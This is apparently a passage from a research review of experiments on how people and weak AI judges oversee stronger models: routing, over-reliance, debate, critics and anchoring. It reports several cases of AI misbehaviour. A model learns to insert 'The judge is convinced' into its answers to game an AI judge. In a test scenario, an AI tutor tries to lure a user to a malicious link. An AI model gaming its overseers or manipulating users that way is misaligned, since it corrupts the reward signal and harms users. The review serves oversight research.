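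Evidence without a judgement was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy, and the only kind that raised accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. But the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the unassisted group, and even if none had any effect, at least one difference this large would appear by chance up to a fifth of the time. Raters shown evidence did significantly better than raters shown opposed arguments or a judgement with confidence, but not significantly better than the other assisted groups. The pattern in the table is more convincing than the overall gain, because the harm from judgements with reasoning was large and very unlikely to be chance.

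Jain and colleagues point out a further reason for caution. They divided the sentences by whether the AI's final judgement was right, but a wrong judgement can rest on sound evidence. The fact-checker might, for example, quote a page that gives the correct date of a treaty, then confuse the signing with the date it took effect. A rater who sees only the quotation may well reach the right answer. The experiment therefore shows that good evidence can help raters even when the AI's judgement is wrong, but it doesn't show that they can resist misleading evidence.

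The best kind of help also depends on how accurate the AI is. If raters reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, judgement with reasoning would beat evidence alone once the AI was right on about three quarters of the items. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller kinds of help worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident. But the AI alone did even better on those sentences, so there was little reason to involve a person.

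The two opposed arguments may have had no effect because raters ignored them. They were twice as long as the next longest kind of help, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides. The lack of effect is weak evidence against using debate between AI systems to help people judge.

Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of help than with none, and longest with search results alone. In a related experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus made unassisted raters more accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still over-relied on them. Carelessness therefore seems unlikely to be the main cause of over-reliance.

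### What changed with practice

To combine evidence with routing, Jain and colleagues needed enough ratings per sentence for a majority vote, so they ran another wave in which 264 raters saw search results and evidence. On the 280 sentences, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 84.5%. Using this vote for the low-confidence sentences and the AI's verdicts for the others was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters had worked alone.

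The evidence may not explain all of those two points, because the researchers had opened the new wave to people who had taken part before, so some of the raters were more experienced. This could make a large difference. In a third round of experiments, with about 470 raters in each condition, unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave.

The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences separately from the accuracy of the whole system, which combines the AI's confident verdicts with a human majority vote. The two figures in the first row come from separate early waves.

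| Raters and help | Individual raters, 280 sentences | Routing with majority vote, all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Early waves, no help | 67.3% | 89.3% |
| Wave open to earlier participants, evidence | 75.1% | 91.3% |
| Practised raters, no help | 74.1% | 90.3% |
| Practised raters, evidence | no significant change | 90.5% |
| Practised raters, everything | 70.0% | 88.9% |

Practised raters gained nothing measurable from the evidence, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. Raters who saw the full output were right about 69% of the time in the earlier experiment and 70.0% in this one, while unassisted raters improved from 67.3% to 74.1%. The full output seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of practice. A likely reason is that better raters would have got more answers right on their own, so they make more new mistakes when they follow an AI that is right only 60.5%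 of the time.

Some of the improvement may reflect which raters chose to return, since the study compares waves of raters rather than tracking individuals. Either way, an employer who tested a tool on new graders and kept using it for a year could miss when it began to do harm. Routing was still useful, because every combination in the table beat the AI's 87.7%.

### The same methods on other tasks

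Routing may work unusually well for fact-checking. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, applied similar methods to questions about science, logic puzzles, long stories, web searches and conversations in which an AI might be deceptive. They used GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and 420 non-expert participants.

The researchers asked the model each question 20 times and took its most common answer. They averaged the confidence levels the model reported in the runs that gave that answer, then adjusted them to match its actual accuracy on a separate set of questions. They also used that separate set to choose their cut-offs, which avoids the inflation in the fact-checking result.

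On 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, the human majority vote 49.9% and individual people 43.5%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points, or about four questions, better than the model alone. The researchers estimated that a study of this size had only about a 5% chance of detecting a gain that small.

The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of questions. A perfect routing rule could therefore have raised accuracy to about 78%, but the actual rule achieved very little of that gain. One problem was that the questions the model was unsure about were also hard for people. The test set included 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident, roughly the bottom tenth for most kinds of task. On these, the model was right 37.7% of the time, the human majority 35.2% and individual people 28.4%. Even on these questions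 the AI was more accurate than people, unlike in the fact-checking study.

On the deception tasks, the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so no confidence cut-off could have picked out its mistakes. Routing by confidence would therefore not help an organisation that wanted people to catch deceptive AI behaviour, although people did catch some cases that the model missed.

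Xu and colleagues also gave people the model's two most likely answers to the 122 low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. Individuals' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly.

| Individual people, low-confidence questions | No help | Model's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
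| Model wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The second row could easily be due to chance. Xu and colleagues call the pattern over-reliance, noting that people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time when the model was wrong. But people were slightly more accurate on these questions with the suggestions than without them, so it is fairer to say that the suggestions did little to help people correct the model.

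A reading of individual questions suggests when such help works. With a suggested answer, people knew what to look for in a long story and could confirm it in the text. On tedious puzzles, some people seem to have accepted a wrong suggestion instead of doing the careful work that would have given the right answer. They also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was correct.

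In another condition, the model split each question into smaller tasks, asked people for help with the ones it was unsure about, and put together a final answer. This worked well for some searches that needed several facts, but it produced no correct answers on the 17 low-confidence deception questions. In one case, an AI tutor had tried to get a user to click on a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model broke the problem into questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away, and never asked whether the tutor's behaviour was suspicious. An AI that decides what a grader looks at can therefore cause her to miss an error, even if it gives her no verdict.

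A better rule might route questions by type instead of by the model's confidence, as the translation editor does when she keeps the idioms for herself. In one set of conversations, people caught attempts to manipulate the user that the model missed, such as steering a chat towards a researcher's email address. The model caught technical threats that people missed, such as disguised links. In the web-search questions, all 12 that only people got right needed a single fact, whereas the model was better at linking several facts. Xu and colleagues noticed these patterns only after seeing the answers, so the patterns still need to be tested on new questions.

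### Whether a weaker AI makes a better partner

The two studies raise the question of whether people do better with an AI that is weaker or stronger than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. To compare results across different tasks, it expressed each one as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary.

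On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination fell well short of the AI when the AI was better (−0.54), but it beat both when the people were better (+0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with experiments that used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and the AI 73%, but people who saw the AI's answers were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and people who saw its answers 69%. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

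That explanation is plausible for the birds. If the people and the AI made errors independently, at least one would be right about 95% of the time. Reaching 90% would then mean that people usually chose well when the two disagreed. In some versions of the experiment, the people also saw how accurate the AI was on that type of photograph, which a grader with an unfamiliar judge would not know.

Part of the contrast, though, arises because the person had the final say in more than 95% of the AI systems in the analysis. Someone who ignores a weaker AI still matches the better of the two, so she loses nothing on this measure, but if she ignores a stronger AI, she falls short by the whole difference between them. The measure therefore favours weaker AIs even when people are equally reluctant to follow either kind.

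However, a stronger AI improved people's accuracy more than a weaker one did, with gains of +0.74 and +0.46 over people working alone. A developer who needs the most accurate grades and is free to choose the judge has no reason to prefer a weak one.

Newer evidence gives less support to the idea that weaker AIs make good partners. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, but only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone. Combinations of people and AI again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). They beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were stronger. When people are stronger, a combination that beats them also beats the AI, so the large gain in the earlier analysis did not clearly reappear.

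The two analyses cover different kinds of AI, which may explain why their results differ. Most of the older systems were not generative, and people may have found their mistakes easier to recognise. Vaccaro and colleagues treat their comparisons between types of experiment as exploratory, because features such as the task and the strength of the AI tend to vary together. They also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work.

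The analyses also differ on explanations. The earlier one found that showing an explanation or a confidence level did not significantly change how well people and AI did together. In the newer one, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations. The fact-checking study may reconcile these findings. If explanations make people follow an AI more often whether it is right or wrong, they will help when the AI is usually right and do little good, or even cause harm, when it isn't.

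In the newer analysis, dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results than either people alone or whichever of the two did better alone. Only three experiments in the earlier analysis had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. Routing is one way of dividing work, and in the fact-checking study it still improved results after the AI's help had stopped benefiting individual raters. By then, the unassisted raters' lead over the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences had grown from about 7 percentage points to about 14.

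## Experiments in which graders check answers beyond their own knowledge

A grader without training in surgery or contract law usually knows less about those subjects than the AI whose answers she is checking. In most of the experiments below, people answered hard questions with help from an AI that knew more than they did, so it was not a weaker judge in the sense of being less accurate. The results still matter for weaker judges because they show how graders come to defer to an AI, and how a grader who mostly defers can appear to be checking.

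### Talking with a model that knows more

If an AI is better at a task than every human, nobody can tell whether a method of overseeing it worked. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this problem, known as sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts score the results at the end.

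Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simplified version, using existing answer keys in place of the experts. They used two sets of four-option questions. MMLU has practice exam questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story. Participants chatted freely with a model, restarting the conversation if they wanted, and then chose an answer.

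| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Individual people with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people's combined vote, unaided | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Four people's combined vote, with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People scored much higher when they talked with the model than they or the model did alone. Most of the experiments on advice and fact-checking did not show this complementarity.

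Some features of the design may have helped. Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers left out one from each group who had outscored the model without its help. They acknowledge that this exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model's help fails. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, although their accuracy barely improved from the first half of the work to the second.

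With the model's help, participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY, close to their actual accuracy. But on the MMLU questions where the combined vote's confidence was 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants described several ways of testing the model. They asked it for separate facts before asking the whole question, or presented each option as a true-or-false question in a new conversation. For the stories, they asked for quotations and checked whether they appeared in the text. These techniques resemble oversight and could plausibly explain the gain.

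### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found a pattern that casts doubt on this explanation. On MMLU, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered wrongly. When the experiment was repeated with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Accuracy in the original experiment was highest when participants asked the model nothing. Accuracy was also lower when participants cleared the conversation, which they did to cross-examine the model.

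Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain may have come from a simple strategy in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the others. For example, suppose a grader knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions and guesses on the other 60, so she gets about 70 right unaided. The model gets 76 right, made up of 30 of the 40 she knows and 46 of the other 60. If she answers her 40 herself and accepts the model's answers to the rest, she gets 86 right, more than she or the model would get alone.

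She detected no errors. She never looked at the model's answers to her own 40 questions, and she accepted all 14 of its mistakes on the other 60. The table shows what happens as the model improves.

| Model | Right on the 40 she knows | Right on the other 60 | Model alone | Answer or defer | Errors she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 30 | 46 | 76 | 86 | 14 |
| Improved | 36 | 52 | 88 | 92 | 8 |
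| Knows all that she knows | 40 | 54 | 94 | 94 | 6 |

Her gain over the model is the number of questions she knows and it gets wrong, which falls from 10 to 4 to zero. Her score keeps rising, so an employer might think the oversight is improving even as her contribution disappears. If she is also wrong about 4 of the 40 answers she thinks she knows, she scores 90 with the last model, which scores 94 without her.

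The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern even if the conversations helped. Participants also sent more than four messages on average before a correct answer, so they usually can't have asked just once and accepted the reply.

However, judging by the published scores, the strategy could account for the whole gain on MMLU. If people knew some answers and guessed at random on the rest, their unaided score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43%. The model alone scored between 57% and 66%, depending on the prompt. Deferring to it on the remaining questions would give a total of 76% to 80%, slightly above the 75.4% that people scored with the model's help. This assumes that the model does as well on questions people don't know as on the others, and the total would be lower if it does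 worse.

The same calculation gives 72% to 77% for the stories, which also fits the actual score of 76.8%. But Recchia and colleagues doubt that the strategy was useful there, because nobody had time to read a whole story, and they found no link between conversation length and accuracy on those questions. A close match therefore cannot show which strategy people used.

On MMLU, pooling four people's answers raised accuracy by nearly nine percentage points when they worked unaided but by less than three when they had the model's help, perhaps because they had taken some of the same errors from it. On the stories, pooling added nine points even with the model's help. There, participants could check the model's quotations against the text, much like the fact-checking raters who saw evidence without a verdict. People may therefore have done more real checking on the stories than on the exam questions.

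### Questions on which people had little to add

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether people could catch a model's errors without already knowing the answers. The questions each had two options and covered subjects that few participants had studied: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each, discussed each one with the OpenAI model GPT-3.5 and then answered again. They could not use the internet. The researchers chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on three of each person's four. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. The researchers recommended the questioning techniques from the earlier study to all participants, and half also read an argument for each answer before the conversation.

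At first, people were right 55% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. After the conversation, those who had not read the two arguments were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read them were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model. Both groups would have done at least as well by accepting the model's answer every time.

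People in the experiment did some real checking. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, people got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. The rest included slips and lucky guesses. But the published totals imply that people also gave wrong answers to about 18% of the questions the model had got right, so they lost more correct answers than they gained. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

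Reading the two arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned this comparison. People who read the arguments also gave less accurate probabilities overall, perhaps because those who did not read them trusted the model more firmly and it was mostly correct. Raters in the fact-checking study did not clearly benefit from opposed arguments.

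The second experiment gave people more money, more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions. For each question, they stated a probability for each option, read GPT-4's answer, revised their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using other AI tools, and revised their probabilities again. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

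Half the participants also saw six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One problem asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". One of GPT-4's suggestions was to look up the verb in each of the two options.

The research questions did not improve accuracy overall. People who saw them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who saw only GPT-4's answer, and accepting every answer would again have scored 75%. In the first wave of recruits, people who saw the questions did significantly worse than those who didn't. The difference disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers changed the instructions and added a bonus of $15 for each correct answer.

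Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Scores varied much less among the people who saw GPT-4's answers, which would happen if most of those people accepted most of the answers. But ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers lowered the best people's scores, and the experimenters did not assign the ten at random.

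### Why research made people surer of wrong answers

After reading GPT-4's answer, participants researched the question and became still more confident in that answer, even when it was wrong. This happened despite the bonus for correct answers. Recchia and colleagues think the cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes.

A grader can reason correctly and still become surer of a wrong answer. Suppose she is 75% sure that an AI's answer is right, and she checks one of its claims. Such claims hold up in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Her confidence should rise to 78% if the claim holds up, even if the answer is wrong, and drop to 43% if the claim fails. Over many wrong answers, her average confidence should fall to 71%, because a failed check, though less common, lowers her confidence much more than a successful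 one raises it.

In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose. This suggests that people overestimated how strongly each confirmed claim supported the answer, or failed to find the claims that would have exposed the error. One participant wrote that no information had "specifically disputed" GPT-4's answer, and concluded that it must be correct. However, all the wrong answers came from the same 12 questions, and online searches may have been unusually misleading for those questions.

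People could partly tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first experiment, the odds they gave to the model's answer typically rose about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. In the second, they also moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. But the research questions did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the questions moved less towards GPT-4's answer than those who did not when it was right, and no less when it was wrong.

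Poor guidance was probably part of the reason. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems GPT-4 got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the questions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%.

Recchia and colleagues say their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and all their questions had two options. Participants may have differed in effort, and the bias might be weaker among experts or on answers that are easier to check. Within those limits, the second result is fairly firm, because the published figures suggest that guidance of this quality is unlikely to have raised accuracy on these questions by more than about one percentage point.

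### Critics that name a fault

With GPT-4's research questions, people knew where to look but had to find any error themselves, whereas a critic names the error. In one example from OpenAI, a user wants a program that opens only files inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checks whether the file's path begins with those characters. The critic points out that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A grader could confirm this by trying "/safedir2".

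The best-known experiment with human graders and critics is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from the GPT-4 family. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a critic called CriticGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. Contractors then compared and rated several critiques of the altered code. They knew where the bug was, so they could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT was trained to write the kind of critique that contractors rated highly.

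Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to a human one 63% of the time. That test probably favoured the human reviewers, since it contained only errors a person had already noticed.

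CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A critic that lists more faults finds more of the real ones but also makes more false claims. The researchers could adjust the length of the list, but they did not know which length would help graders most.

Some reviewers received CriticGPT's critique as a draft that they could edit. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their finished critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's but had fewer false or trivial complaints, and they were more thorough than those of people working alone. No setting of CriticGPT alone achieved the same combination. The reviewers did better than if they had deferred to CriticGPT because they removed false claims, although they still let through more false claims than they would have made unaided.

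McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one grader had already rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the response with access to the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the response's rating. When a different grader reviewed "flawless" responses without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

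The 24% comes only from responses that CriticGPT had flagged, which probably contained more errors to begin with, so the comparison does not show that critiques made graders four times as good at finding errors. The study also had no gold labels to show whether the reviewers were right when they agreed with the critic. Still, the reviewers did not find a serious problem in about three quarters of the flagged responses, so they were not simply accepting what the critic reported.

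The test programs were mostly short, and the researchers did not measure whether better reviews led to better models. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the training data.

Later studies with people add little evidence. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people critiqued an AI's answers to mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam and then gave their own. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 46% for the AI, and people who reviewed earlier critiques were right 56% of the time. But the published percentages are consistent with only 128 answers at each stage, and if that was the sample size, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance.

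Studies in companies mostly record what developers think of AI reviews. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar Sweden generally preferred a version of the tool that showed them an AI review at the start to one they could question when they chose, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference does not show that they caught more bugs. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), eight experienced developers criticised some AI reviews as irrelevant or completely incorrect, so invented faults remained a problem after CriticGPT.

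A critique can also pull graders towards the same overall judgement. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small trial in which four people read an AI's critique of a research paper and scored the work 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The 2026 paper raises anchoring as a concern, but a trial on one research paper cannot show whether the critique made the scores converge.

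### The test a method has to pass

Accepting every answer costs almost nothing and catches no errors, so it is a natural minimum for any method of oversight to beat. Recchia and colleagues recommend that researchers include it as a baseline. Suppose an AI is right on a share a of items. With some method of help, a grader corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones. Her accuracy is then a + (1 − a)c − as, which is higher than the AI's only if

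c / s > a / (1 − a)

The left side is the likelihood ratio of her rejections, and the right side is the odds that the AI is right. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she must be more than three times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and if it is right 95% of the time, more than 19 times as likely. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers and changed about 18% of the right ones to wrong ones, a ratio of roughly two.

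Overall accuracy is not enough to show that a method improves checking, because the answer-or-defer strategy can also pass this test. The grader in the invented example scored 86 with a model that scored 76. Of the 24 questions the model got wrong, she got only 10 right with its help. Unaided, she would have got about 17 right, 10 from knowledge and 7 by guessing. Like the translation editor, she over-relied on the AI even though her total rose. A method that improves checking should raise her accuracy on the questions the AI gets wrong, without making her reject so many correct answers that she would score higher by accepting every AI answer.

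Researchers can measure the first of these effects with inserted errors, like those OpenAI used, and the second with answers known to be right. How much weight each effect should get depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If accepting a wrong answer does twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio for an AI that is right 75% of the time falls from 3 to 1.5. With that weighting, the people who questioned GPT-3.5 did better than they would have by accepting every answer, even though they were less accurate.

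## Studies of weak AI judges

Experiments with human graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers give arguments and critiques to a weak AI model and record whether its verdicts improve. These studies help a grader because they show what may have influenced the AI verdict she sees, and because the weak model stands in for a person who supervises a more capable AI.

### Weak models in place of people

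A study with a weak model can show that an argument contains enough information to correct a less capable reader, but not that graders would use the information or how often they would over-rely on it. A grader may skim a long transcript that a model would read in full, but she can also run a program or ask a colleague. A weak model may also share more of the strong model's mistakes than a grader does, since Shi and colleagues found that models' errors correlated more with each other than with people's.

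An early study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), tested judges ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5, all far behind current models. In "consultancy", one stronger model argued for an answer and the judge could question the model. In "debate", two models argued for opposite answers. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. Whether they were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone depended on the task. Debate helped when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not.

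According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But the consultant in these experiments had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes one-sided advice look worse than it would if the model argued for the answer it reached.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the models chose their own positions. A strong model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the one-sided condition, the judge saw the proposer's defence but no critic. The judge always saw the full problem and the answer.

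The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and producing a new grid exactly. The researchers measured success with macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts and another for "correct" verdicts. The first combines the share of "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect answers the judge catches, and the second does the same for correct answers. A judge that approves everything therefore scores badly even if most answers are correct.

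The accuracies in the table are calculated from the published error rates. The last column shows the change in macro-F1, in percentage points, from one-sided advice to debate.

| Strong model and judge | Judge, answer only | Judge, one-sided advice | Critic | Judge, debate | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 78.3% | 80.5% | 89.4% | 87.9% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 75.8% | 80.8% | 90.9% | 91.7% | +14.0 |
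| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 63.0% | 69.7% | 78.1% | 80.7% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 83.3% | 81.9% | 79.8% | 83.1% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 74.9% | 76.4% | 76.4% | 77.6% | −0.2 |

The critic clearly improved the judge's verdicts in the first three pairings and made no significant difference in the last two. Where it helped, the judge mainly accepted fewer wrong answers. Wrongly accepted answers fell from 16–28% of all answers to 8–19%, and the judge did not reject more correct ones.

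The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3 when the judge had a simpler prompt. The original prompt had told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and test the answer itself, which seems to have led it to invent faults. In one case, it claimed that a correct program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line just above prevented that. With the original prompt and a stronger judge, the gain fell to 3.3 points because the stronger judge needed less help.

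Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the other two, so the study can't show how much each one matters.

The first condition could explain most of the result. In every pairing, the judge's accuracy with debate was within about three points of the critic's own, so a judge that always adopted the critic's verdict without checking anything would have done about as well.

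The gpt-oss critic was less accurate than its judge. Like the judges that approve too much, it could still have helped, because it objected to 47% of the wrong answers and only 4% of the right ones. If its errors were independent of the judge's, an objection should reduce a judge's confidence in an answer from 80% to about 28%. The objections did not measurably help the gpt-oss judge, perhaps because the two models shared many errors or because the judge did not check the objections.

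Removing the later rounds of debate made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Later rounds may matter more in training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward, and an extra rebuttal helped a weakened judge more than a standard one. When trained without a critic, the model learned to insert remarks such as "The judge is convinced" into its answers.

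### Checking a claim or taking it as testimony

A judge can check a critic's objection against the answer, or it can take the objection as testimony, accepting or dismissing it without looking for the fault. Two of the programming tasks show the difference.

The first task was to build a tree, a branching structure with one node at the top and the others below it. A node's subtree is that node and everything beneath it. Given a number of nodes, n, and a target, s, the program had to arrange the nodes so that the sizes of all the subtrees added up to s. The top node's subtree has size n, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has size at least 1, so the total is at least 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a target as impossible only if the target was less than n.

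Without a critic, the judge traced the three examples in the problem and one trivial case, ticked off a list of checks and accepted the program. None of its tests could have exposed the fault. When the critic pointed out the true minimum total, the judge recalculated it, then traced the program with three nodes and a target of 3. The smallest possible total for three nodes is 5, so the program should have rejected the target, but it built a tree. The judge changed its verdict to "incorrect". To do this, it only had to confirm one claim with a small example, not solve the whole problem.

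In the second task, the proposer's program started with m = 1, doubled m until it was at least n, and printed 4m. When n is 0, m never doubles and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic objected that the program failed when n was 0. The gpt-oss judge wrote in a table that the program had a special rule for this case and printed 1, but the program had no such rule. The judge dismissed the objection and accepted the answer with 99% confidence.

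The critic had also made a mistake by predicting that the program would print 0. A grader who checked only that prediction would find it false and might dismiss the objection too. She should check whether the output is right when n is 0, because a critic can identify a real fault and describe it wrongly.

Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus read samples of transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done so.

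| Strong model and judge | One-sided advice | Debate | Critic's first message only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 88% | 91% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 82% | 31% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 67% | 53% | 25% |

The two least capable judges checked less when a critic was present, as if the critic had already done the checking. The drop is too large to be chance, but no person confirmed the AI reader's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. A judge's checking can also be worthless, as the gpt-oss judge's table was. A grader who receives a verdict with a list of completed tests should therefore repeat at least one of them, preferably on a case that isn't in the problem statement.

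In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the study, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions on a small labelled sample before relying on a critic. They studied only five pairings, on tasks with definite answers, and don't claim that the same conditions apply to research plans or essays.

### How an earlier score changes a judge's verdict

Details unrelated to quality can change an AI judge's verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reversed the order of the two answers each judge compared. This changed 32% of the verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 12% to 15% of the verdicts from the more accurate MiniMax models.

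AI judges are also prone to anchoring, as people are. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt called the text a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the pass mark. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores fell most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.41 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's showed no clear change.

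The judges weren't told that the earlier scores were random, so it may have been reasonable to give them some weight. But this meant that their own scores were not independent of the earlier ones. The prompt also included an attempt number, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the earlier score. It also did not test high scores.

The researchers found a similar effect with labels. They used 441 messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these mistakes without seeing the classifier's label, but only 11.3% when it saw the label. On the other 219 messages, showing GPT-4.1 a deliberately wrong label reduced its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

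Telling the judge to ignore earlier evaluations prevented any measurable loss of accuracy on those 219 messages. The same instruction did not help on the one scoring task where Kapetanovic and colleagues tried it, and asking the judge to reason step by step increased the effect there. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is safer.

### Verdicts that change under challenge

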